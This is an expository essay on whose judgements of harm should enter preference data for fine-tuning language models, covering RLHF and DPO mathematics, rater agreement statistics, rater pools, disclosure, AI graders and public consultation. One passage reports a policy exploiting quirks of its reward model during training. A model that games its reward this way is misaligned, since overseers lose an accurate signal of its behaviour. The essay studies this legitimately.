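# Whose judgements of harm should count in preference data for AI fine-tuning

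## How judgements of harm become training data

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of data to make it behave as they want. Much of this smaller set is preference data, which shows which of two or more outputs a person judged better, or how the person scored them. This person is a rater (companies also say annotator, labeller or crowdworker), and all the people whose judgements enter one dataset make up its rater pool. Developers of image models collect judgements on pictures in much the same way.

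In some of these judgements, a rater decides whether an output is unsafe, toxic or offensive, or which of two outputs is more harmful. Fine-tuning then makes the model less likely to produce outputs like those the rater marked down. Raters disagree about harm, and the people an output insults or endangers are often not the ones rating it. So every developer chooses, deliberately or by default, whose judgements go into the data. Whether that choice is good depends partly on what happens to the judgements afterwards.

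### One comparison, from the screen to the model

In an invented example, a user asks for a joke about a deaf man at a job interview, and the model produces two. In joke A, the man mishears every question, while joke B makes fun of the interviewer, who keeps shouting. A rater reads both and selects B as less harmful. In its simplest form, the dataset records only the prompt, the two jokes and the rater's choice.

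Real interfaces often collect more than a choice between two outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant. Raters gave each output a mark from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it denigrated a protected class, and then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Training used the pairs from each ranking, which numbered six for four outputs and 36 for nine. A "yes" on the question about protected classes therefore affected training only to the extent that it also changed the ranking.

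The pairs go to a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. Fitting it requires an assumption about how rewards relate to clicks. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for this purpose. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two jokes:

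P(rater picks B) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of 1, and 88% with a gap of 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 raters pick joke B, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The best fit is the same whether the other 30 raters clicked carelessly or include every deaf rater in the pool.

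The last step changes the language model itself, which the technical literature calls the policy. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. Pushed too far, this produces text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy maximises

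average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw the overrating happen at Anthropic. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first and scored it with the second. The two scores kept together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that the first ran ahead, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of one reward model and no longer gaining by the other.

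This objective has an exact solution, and it gives a simple rule. Write p₀ for the starting model's probabilities and p for those of the ideal policy:

p(B)/p(A) = [p₀(B)/p₀(A)] × exp((r(B) − r(A))/β)

Ideal fine-tuning multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(reward difference / penalty strength β). Under Bradley-Terry, exp(reward difference) is the odds at which raters chose B, here 70 to 30, or 2.33. Fine-tuning therefore multiplies the model's odds of telling joke B over joke A by 2.33 if β is 1, but by 2.33 to the tenth power, roughly 4,800, if β is 0.1. In the second case, a model that began equally likely to tell either joke would now tell joke A about once in 4,800 tries, although three raters in ten preferred it. InstructGPT's β was 0.02, a still weaker penalty. Real training is unlikely to match these figures exactly, because it only approaches the ideal and a reward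 model generalises over many thousands of prompts. But whenever β is below 1, the ideal policy exaggerates the majority's margin, which matters a good deal for anyone in the minority.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the rule around. If the reward gap fixes how far the odds should move, then how far the odds have moved reveals a reward gap, and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward:

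implied reward of an output = β × log[p(output)/p₀(output)]

(A term that depends only on the prompt drops out, because both jokes share it.) Put these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and the loss for the one click on joke B becomes

−log σ( β log[p(B)/p₀(B)] − β log[p(A)/p₀(A)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At the start p equals p₀, so the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of 50%. Each training step then raises the probability of joke B and lowers that of joke A, and the step is larger for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. DPO leaves the question of whose clicks these are exactly where it was. It does remove one checkpoint. With a separate reward model, an auditor can score a batch of jokes about deaf people before any language model has trained on those scores, whereas DPO's implied rewards come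 into being only as the language model itself changes.

### What a harm label records

A rater judging harm often stands in for someone outside the conversation, whereas a rater judging helpfulness stands in for the person who typed the prompt. Early in the InstructGPT project, raters marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the output. A toxic paragraph does damage in a customer chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. They replaced the question with narrower ones about whether the output contains sexual or violent content, denigrates a protected class, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These are easier to answer, but they leave the decision about what counts as harm to whoever writes the questions.

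OpenAI told the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told the same raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The training comparisons are therefore a poor record of what the raters thought about harm.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harm. In the first, raters asked the model for help and chose the better reply. In the second, raters attacked the model, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the *more* harmful reply, so their choice counted against it. Because each red-teaming conversation continued from the worse reply, the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but, the researchers said, was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. The two kinds of label also conflict, as reward models trained mainly on one did much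 worse than chance at predicting the other. The proportions in the mixture therefore matter too, and the researchers reported about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

The stored label leaves out much of a rater's opinion. Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "harmful" for themselves. The interface recorded how strongly a rater preferred one reply, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. A choice between a clean remark and a slightly off-colour one could therefore count as much as a choice between a refusal and a workable plan for a bank robbery. Most such interfaces also lack a way to reject both outputs, so if two jokes about a deaf man are both bad, the less bad one is still recorded as the preferred reply. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) identifies the lack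 of this option as a possible problem for harm in particular.

A click also doesn't record the rater's reason for it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. One reply lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third says to relax and rest. Which is best depends on whether the rater ranks accuracy, referral to experts or reassurance highest, and all three are respectable aims. Buyl and colleagues measured this latitude in Anthropic's data and in a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They judged it excessive and found that raters often used it arbitrarily. Someone who wants ordinary intuitions about harm in the data might welcome the latitude, but it leaves a developer unable to tell from the clicks alone which idea of harm the model has learned.

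### Agreement is not accuracy

People easily confuse the reliability of a set of judgements with its validity. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or one rater at different times, give the same output the same judgement. Validity is how well a judgement measures the harm it is meant to measure.

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which raters agree, and it flatters them when harm is rare. Suppose two raters mark the same 100 outputs:

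| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater 1: not harmful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 outputs out of 100. But two people who each marked a tenth of the outputs at random would agree on about 82 of them, one as harmful (0.1 × 0.1) and 81 as harmless (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa takes out that chance agreement:

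kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of raters, even when some verdicts are missing. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The two raters disagreed on 10% of outputs. Of their 200 verdicts, 20 were "harmful", so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 18.1% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.181, or 0.45.

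Suppose eight of the 85 outputs in the bottom right cell contain a term that deaf readers know as an insult but neither rater recognises. Those eight count as agreement. Better instructions and more practice could raise kappa to 1 without revealing any of them. Finding them requires a judgement from someone other than the two raters, and then somebody has to explain why that person's judgement should prevail.

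Published agreement figures for preference data are mostly raw percentages. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. With two options in random order, chance gives about 50% agreement, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.26 and 72.6% to roughly 0.45 (the second figure is less certain because InstructGPT's raters could declare ties). These percentages cover judgements of overall quality and helpfulness as well as harm, and they were measured on samples of the comparisons. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so disagreement on them can't be measured.

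Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on which people they had hired. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose data was used in training. They also recruited new raters who had not taken the screening test, and these preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. This is decent evidence that the model was not just fitted to a few individuals' tastes. It is much weaker evidence about people outside the pool, because the new raters came from the same two vendors as the old ones.

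### Who the raters have been

The best-documented pools of labellers worked on older models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which passages were sensitive, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging and considered their answers when hiring.

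Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. The respondents were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or over. Seventeen had a university degree. Two (10.5%) identified as Black, and nobody identified as Middle Eastern or Indigenous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model followed the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts, and they did not claim that any of these groups was the right source. They suggested that when an output mainly affects a minority, the judgements of raters from that minority might deserve more weight.

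Anthropic's pool was more lopsided. Bai and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and others on Upwork, and found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They vetted the workers whose choices would define "harmful" mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges of replies.

Kirk and colleagues reviewed 95 papers on learning from human feedback, up to February 2023, and looked closely at 50 that trained large language models. Most of the papers relied on fewer than 100 people, and in at least 13 the authors did part of the work themselves. Only nine of the 50 documented their workforce well. The review repeats the figure that 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's dataset. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions with the help of web searches, the top five raters gave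 half of the feedback, though they were judging the quality of answers more than harm. Twenty people cannot represent many others, but the number of raters doesn't show whether a larger pool would have judged harm differently.

### What developers disclose now

Outsiders know less about more recent models than these older papers told them about earlier ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on a hundred indicators of openness. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from substantial revisions to the indicators, but Wan and colleagues also report that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training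 data was among the topics companies were least open about.

Three of Wan and colleagues' hundred indicators concern human raters. They cover the five largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions the developer gave, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. A company's total score does not show how it did on these three. The standard of openness is fairly demanding, but by the indicators' definitions, a developer could meet it in full without publishing how many people judged harm, which communities they belonged to, how often they disagreed, or what it did about the disagreements. Its disclosures could therefore leave open whose idea of harm its model follows.

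Harm judgements can also come from an AI grader, a language model that judges outputs in place of a human rater. Buyl and colleagues describe the practice as popular because human raters cost more. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known version, people write a list of principles and a model applies them. According to Anthropic's public description, the model draws one principle from the list each time it compares two outputs, so no single comparison weighs all of them. AI graders shift influence from the pool of raters to the few people who write the principles and to whatever the grading model learned in its own training. The index has indicators for the sources and purposes of synthetic data, but none for how many harm judgements came from people and how many from AI graders.

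### Four answers

Proposals about whose judgements should count fall into four groups.

One approach is to write down rules for what counts as harm and have trained raters or AI graders apply them, so that a verdict depends on the rules and as little as possible on who is judging.

Another approach is to survey a representative sample of the public and pool their answers, on the grounds that a system that affects everyone should be accountable to everyone.

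A third approach would give more weight to the people an output is about or would harm, since they may recognise harms that others miss and they suffer the consequences of a mistake.

The fourth is to keep different groups' judgements separate in the data, and perhaps in the models, and to choose among them for each use.

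## The case for written rules, applied by trained raters or AI graders

The case for written rules begins with a company's responsibility for what its chatbot produces. If a reply helps someone poison a neighbour, courts and journalists will hold the company responsible, even if a contractor thought the reply was fine. Since the company takes the blame for harm, the argument goes, it should define harm in writing and have raters apply that definition even when they disagree with it.

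Writing the definition down also lets outsiders challenge it. An association of deaf people that dislikes a rule about jokes can quote the rule and demand a better one, which it can't easily do with 44,000 ratings from strangers. The best version of this view therefore assumes that developers publish the values they use, not that their values are better than everyone else's. A developer that keeps its rules secret loses much of the benefit.

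Some judgements of harm also depend on facts that few people know. It takes a microbiologist to judge whether a page about growing bacteria would help someone build a weapon. A survey of the public would measure how frightening the page looks, even though a dull paragraph may supply the one missing step and an alarming one may be ordinary coursework. This argument does not extend to insults and stereotypes, since a microbiologist has no special authority on whether a joke about a deaf man is cruel. The case for written rules there has to rest on accountability and consistency.

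### Surveying beliefs or applying one

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the terms usually used in this debate. In descriptive annotation, raters label according to their own beliefs, and the labels are treated as a very detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a single belief spelled out in the guidelines and are discouraged from using their own.

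The choice between descriptive and prescriptive datasets changes what a disagreement means. When two raters split over a post in a descriptive dataset, they may hold different views, and the split is worth keeping. In a prescriptive dataset, the same split means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should fix the problem. Röttger and colleagues think neither approach is inherently better. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive data, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive data (Facebook's moderators worked from guidelines that ran to 300 pages). They object to datasets whose makers never chose between the two. Anthropic's early harm data is a fairly good example. Raters used their own idea of harm, as in a survey, and training then merged their choices into one reward, as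 if they had all applied the same standard.

To show how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts to mark as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group made the same judgement with only a short definition.

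| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters and measures agreement beyond chance. The raw percentages mean little here. The kappas imply that the raters who went by personal feeling would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance alone, so their 73.9% is a poor result.

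The control group's result is the most relevant to preference data. Its raters were given a definition and a question worded as though a rule existed, yet they agreed no better than people who were going by feeling. Disagreements in both groups also tended to be about the same posts, which suggests that the control group relied on their own views. Raters told only to choose the more harmful of two replies are probably in much the same position. A developer who wants raters to follow a rule has to write a long one and train people to use it.

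The experiment was small and measured only agreement. It could not show whether the belief that the guidelines brought raters round to was a good one. Guidelines that told raters to mark every post of more than 100 characters as hateful would have pushed kappa close to 1. Röttger and colleagues, who set out the prescriptive approach, accept that somebody has to choose the belief, and that the choice may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. They also concede that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with personal judgement, and they recommend a diverse group of raters even when the aim is to suppress individual opinion. The rule-writer therefore still has to care who the raters are.

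### What rules leave to the people applying them

Lawyers have argued for decades about how much freedom a judge has when the law runs out or two principles collide. Buyl and colleagues used that debate to measure the freedom of raters. They took 21 principles that an earlier project had drawn up with public input, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide for each principle separately which of two replies followed it better, or whether the principle favoured neither. Every pair of replies then falls into one of three classes:

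- consensus, where at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other
- conflict, where two principles favour different replies
- indifference, where no principle favours either

The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs in Anthropic's harm data and in PKU-SafeRLHF. A rater then has to decide which principle matters more, and has no guidance in cases of indifference, where no principle favours either response. Rule-writers can't easily avoid both problems, because adding principles to reduce indifference tends to create conflicts, and narrowing them to reduce conflicts brings indifference back.

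Where the principles did agree, the human label contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, so these figures don't show them disobeying rules. Buyl and colleagues applied the principles afterwards using GPT-4o, and some of the mismatch may come from GPT-4o misreading what a principle required. GPT-4o's own preferences opposed the consensus in fewer than 1% of cases, which is unsurprising, since it had defined the consensus. The figures do suggest that a developer who publishes a reasonable list of principles, but trains on preferences from raters who weren't given them, could be describing a noticeably different model from the one it is building.

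Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, closes that gap by having a language model apply the written principles itself. Anthropic described two phases. In the first, the model writes a reply, criticises it against a principle and revises it, and the revisions become training examples. In the second, the model compares pairs of outputs, and its choices replace those of human raters in reinforcement learning. A single principle is drawn for each critique and each comparison, so every principle is used over many draws.

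Drawing principles one at a time settles conflicts between them at random. Suppose three principles bear on a pair of replies, two favouring reply A and one favouring reply B. If each is equally likely to be drawn, A wins two thirds of the comparisons. A reward model that fits those odds gives A a lead of ln 2, about 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the ideal fine-tuned model multiplies its odds of giving reply A by 1,024. The number of principles on each side therefore affects how strongly the model favours a reply. Someone who writes three overlapping sentences about racism and one about free speech has weighted them three to one wherever they clash, perhaps without intending to.

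A model given the whole list of principles may still rank them differently from people. Buyl and colleagues worked out each grader's ranking from which principles won when two conflicted, then calculated the share of pairs that the grader and the human raters put in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o differed from the human raters on 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, all three were closer to the human raters, at 25%, 22% and 16% respectively. These models are now well behind the leading ones, so the exact numbers are dated. The human raters most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, while the models mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest.

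Many people would prefer the models' ranking of the principles, but it came from the models' earlier training and isn't written in the principles themselves. Outsiders were supposed to be able to dispute the ranking, and they can't find it in the published document. Judges also use discretion in ranking principles, but they work within a system that builds up precedents slowly and leaves time for review and correction. Buyl and colleagues point out that AI labelling has no such system, and that a model can repeat one reading of a principle across millions of conversations at once.

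### Telling mistakes from disagreements

A developer who uses written rules needs to know why raters still disagree, because the remedy depends on the cause and a majority vote treats every cause the same way. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes. Some raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, and better training and quality control will help. Sometimes the policy is unclear and needs rewriting. And sometimes raters understand the policy but hold different values, which calls for a discussion about whose values the model should follow.

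Asking raters to explain themselves is slow, and people often give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's unstated rules from the labels. Software lists the safety-related concepts in each text, such as "weaponry" or "drug acquisition". A simple model then learns which combinations lead that rater to answer "unsafe". For example, a rater's rule might be to label a text unsafe if it mentions weaponry, or if it mentions substances together with ways of taking them. Comparing two raters means looking for rules that only one of them uses.

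As a check, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone. For five AI graders on two safety datasets, the simple rules predicted between 71% and 83% of verdicts on texts that weren't used to fit them. They also predicted 91% of the original human labels on one of the datasets. This is useful for auditors but a little worrying for the argument from expertise, because judgements about drugs and weapons seem to depend largely on which topics a text mentions, and an expert would care more about whether the instructions work.

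The researchers then applied the method to DICES, a set of chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by more than a hundred people. Some raters mistakenly marked a reply unsafe because the user had written something vile, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. Safety experts had labelled those replies safe, and Oesterling and colleagues blame the disagreement on an unclear policy. They also found differences between groups of raters, which they attribute to values. For instance, raters with a college education were more likely to object when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough.

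An unclear policy and a difference in values are probably not as separate as this sounds. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is often blurry. They give the example of a principle that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which nobody can make precise without deciding whose idea of equality to use. The same problem arises if a user makes a racist remark and the chatbot changes the subject to the weather. A policy team can add a sentence that makes this acceptable, and raters will then agree more often. But anyone who thought the chatbot had let the insult pass will still think so, and the team will have overruled them with what looks like a clarification.

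AI graders disagree too. Oesterling and colleagues had their five AI graders label answers from the drugs, weapons and banned substances category of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each pair of graders disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers, even when the two models came from the same family. One answer that split the graders almost evenly was advice to make a floor slippery with water or floor wax.

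That result came from GPT-4o, its smaller version and three small models from the Chinese Qwen family, all of them old by now. More importantly, the graders had no written policy to apply. Each received only the text and a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", which is even less guidance than the short definition in the hate-speech experiment. So the 10–20% is not evidence that written rules fail, only that many labels can depend on a developer's choice of grader when nobody has written the rules down.

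### Can an AI grader stand in for a person?

Given detailed rules, AI graders can match people quite closely. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, gave 18 bilingual raters guidelines that mirrored the instructions in GPT-4o's prompt. On a sample of 3,000 outputs, GPT-4o and the raters agreed at an average kappa of 0.64. *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority verdict of human raters. Kappa was 0.90 for the severity of the harm and averaged 0.79 over a set of labels for the replies. Each of the 35 raters labelled only 20 samples.

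These are good results for anyone who wants rules applied cheaply. But they measure agreement with a single final human label, which a senior reviewer settled in the first case and a vote in the second. A grader could reach a kappa of 0.90 with a majority while contradicting the same minority every time.

Earlier results were less favourable to AI graders. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that AI safety judges agreed with human raters only 62–71% of the time overall, and that every judge fell below 60% on self-harm. How far AI graders can replace people seems to depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

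The best-known comparison of AI and human judgements of harm is now mostly of historical interest, but its design is still instructive. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 rate the 350 conversations in a version of DICES with 112 human raters. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of raters who had called each conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. GPT-4's correlation was higher than that of about four fifths of the individual raters.

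GPT-4 predicted the average rating better than most people did, but that is an odd standard for deciding whose judgement should count. Someone who spots an insult that most others miss scores worse for it. A correlation of 0.59 also accounts for only about 35% of the variation between conversations, so GPT-4's ratings still missed much of what people thought.

Some of the gap arose because GPT-4 was more relaxed than the crowd about advice and stricter about prejudice. In 27 conversations, GPT-4 saw no problem but most people did. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given bland advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter, and the raters apparently didn't want a chatbot advising on such things at all. In another 21 conversations, GPT-4 saw a problem but most people didn't. In 15 of these, the chatbot had said something biased, often a flattering stereotype, or had failed to object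 to a hateful remark. Whether GPT-4 or the crowd was right depends on the policy the developer wants, so a correlation can't show which was right.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a more careful test of whether an AI grader can replace a person. They draw a panel of human labels for each output, three in their illustration, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the panel. Then they swap one human label for the AI's and calculate alpha again. With their standard settings, the model passes if

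alpha with the AI label > human alpha − 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

in at least 95% of repeated random samples. If the people's alpha is 0.40, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.34. The margin is wider where people disagree more, on the grounds that a replacement shouldn't have to be more consistent than the task allows.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, many of them unrelated to harm. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). When the researchers picked the best of five ways of prompting each model, that rose to 95 (47%). The pass rate depended strongly on the dataset, so a developer can't assume a grader that works on one kind of harm will work on another.

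The test also rewards a model for agreeing with the consensus. If one of the three people on a panel dissents and the AI's label replaces the dissent with the majority view, alpha goes up. Omar and colleagues designed the test for the signal that raters share, and they warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. If a grader is supposed to suit every group, they propose running the test separately within each one. They also advise against using the test where human agreement is below about 0.2. Agreement was right at that limit among the raters who went by personal feeling in the hate-speech experiment, so a pass may not mean much on the most contested judgements of harm.

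*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people, and that models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. Much of what looks like model error may therefore be ambiguity in the text or the instructions. A developer could let AI graders label the texts they agree on and send the rest to people.

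There is also fairly little evidence that AI graders side with one demographic group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared AI labels with those of individual raters on three datasets. On HS-Brexit, the hate speech dataset, the AI's error rate was between 15% and 23% for every group. No difference between groups on any of the datasets was significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Movva and colleagues also found no significant differences by race and gender, though they warned that their data was too limited to rule them out.

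Equal error rates are less reassuring than they seem, though. Suppose two groups disagree about 20 of every 100 outputs, and a grader sides with each group on ten of them. The grader's error rate is 10% for both groups, but its labels represent neither group's view of those 20 outputs and don't show that the groups disagreed.

### Predicting who will object

An AI grader could still replace a varied pool of raters if it could predict how different people would react. Movva and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a conversation and two groups, such as white and Black raters, and asking it which group had found the conversation more unsafe. Its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences between the groups.

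The weakness seems to persist in models newer than GPT-4. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues found in *Learning Who Disagrees* (2026) that prompted language models failed to recover the structure of human disagreement, even when they reasoned step by step before answering. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion across several tasks.

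Shetty and colleagues built an alternative, DiADEM, a neural network that learns from people's ratings and demographic details. It learns how much weight to give each characteristic, such as age or race, when predicting a person's verdict. Its training also penalises it for misjudging how divided people are over an output. If half the raters mark an output unsafe, the variance of their verdicts is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and if one in ten does, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The training would penalise a network that predicted the same variance for both. On DICES, DiADEM's predicted disagreement had a correlation of 0.75 with the real disagreement. Race and age mattered most, both on DICES and on a dataset of politically offensive text.

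A correlation of 0.75 is evidence against the idea that disagreement about harm is mostly careless clicking, because carelessness wouldn't be so predictable. But it doesn't help a developer who hoped to manage without a varied pool of raters. DiADEM learned the pattern from the ratings of such a pool, and the models that had only a prompt didn't find it.

### Why agreement among graders is weak evidence

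Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI graders disagreed with one another less than human raters did on safety tasks. This agreement is evidence that the graders judge harm correctly only to the extent that they could have made mistakes independently of one another.

If three graders each misjudge 20% of outputs and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on only 0.8% of outputs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and a unanimous verdict will be wrong about 1.5% of the time. Any two of them will agree on 68% of outputs. If the three instead learned from much the same text and make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every output. Their reliability will then be perfect, but their unanimous verdicts will be wrong 20% of the time.

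Real AI graders fall somewhere between these extremes, but they have a lot in common because they learn from overlapping text and developers often train one model on another's outputs. *Safer or Luckier?* concludes that AI safety evaluators are not robust to artefacts, meaning features of an answer unrelated to its safety. If several graders favoured the same style of answer, they would agree more often but judge less accurately. Human raters using the same guidelines have a milder version of this problem, since they will all miss whatever the guidelines omit.

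Checking whether the graders' verdicts are valid requires evidence from outside the panel. For weapons advice, a specialist can work out whether the instructions would succeed. No comparable test exists for whether a joke demeans deaf people, so the developer has to check that verdict by asking people, and must again decide which people to ask.

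## The case for pooling the judgements of a representative public

One way to decide whether a joke demeans deaf people is to ask a representative sample, a group whose mix of people matches that of a larger population. People of every age, religion and political party use the same few chatbots, and none of them elected the staff who write a company's rules. Pooling the sample's judgements gives every member of the population roughly the same chance of taking part and the same weight in the result.

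### An equal say

The best-known philosophical argument for pooling the public's judgements comes from Gabriel (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, which borrows from John Rawls the idea that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value and will go on doing so. Even a developer that discovered the true moral theory would have no reliable way to persuade everyone else of it, so building the theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel thinks this could become a form of domination, and that developers should therefore look for principles that people widely regard as fair.

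Voting is one way to choose the rules. It treats people as equals, and under majority rule more of them live by rules they have endorsed. Gabriel adds that a vote can make a rule legitimate as well as justified. A company might write an excellent rule about jokes at disabled people's expense, but the public's endorsement would bind people to it in a way that the company's good judgement can't.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, use this argument against two common aims for AI: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They object that neither aim adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects, who hold different values. They argue that AI should instead follow whatever principles a fair process produces.

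The legitimacy argument is weaker for pooled ratings than for rules that the public chooses, knowing what they are for. Gabriel distinguishes adding up people's preferences from having people discuss principles democratically and vote on them, and he has more doubts about adding up preferences. Preferences are often inconsistent, they are an unreliable guide to what people want, and maximising preference satisfaction ignores who gains and who loses. A thousand people comparing pairs of jokes are mostly supplying preferences.

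Some philosophers doubt that public involvement in training is the right goal. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would put more effort into making AI accountable to the people its decisions affect. They point out that we usually accept controversial decisions from unelected public health officials because the officials answer to elected bodies and give reasons that others can challenge. Anonymous ratings offer neither safeguard. But a developer could consult the public and also answer to it afterwards.

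### Capture and error

Whoever chooses the raters can influence the results. OpenAI, for example, screened InstructGPT's raters with a test that favoured people who agreed with its own researchers. Any well-organised group can flood an open consultation with its members. A random draw prevents both problems because neither the company nor the group decides who takes part, although the company can still choose the questions.

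A large sample also reduces the influence of any one tired or eccentric rater. If the public is evenly split on whether an output is harmful, the share of raters who call it harmful will usually fall within 22 percentage points of the true figure in a random sample of 20, and within about 3 points in a sample of 1,000.

A more ambitious version of this argument applies to questions that have a right answer, where pooling can cancel out the errors that raters make separately. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. But pooling reinforces errors that most raters share. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because most people don't recognise an insult, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

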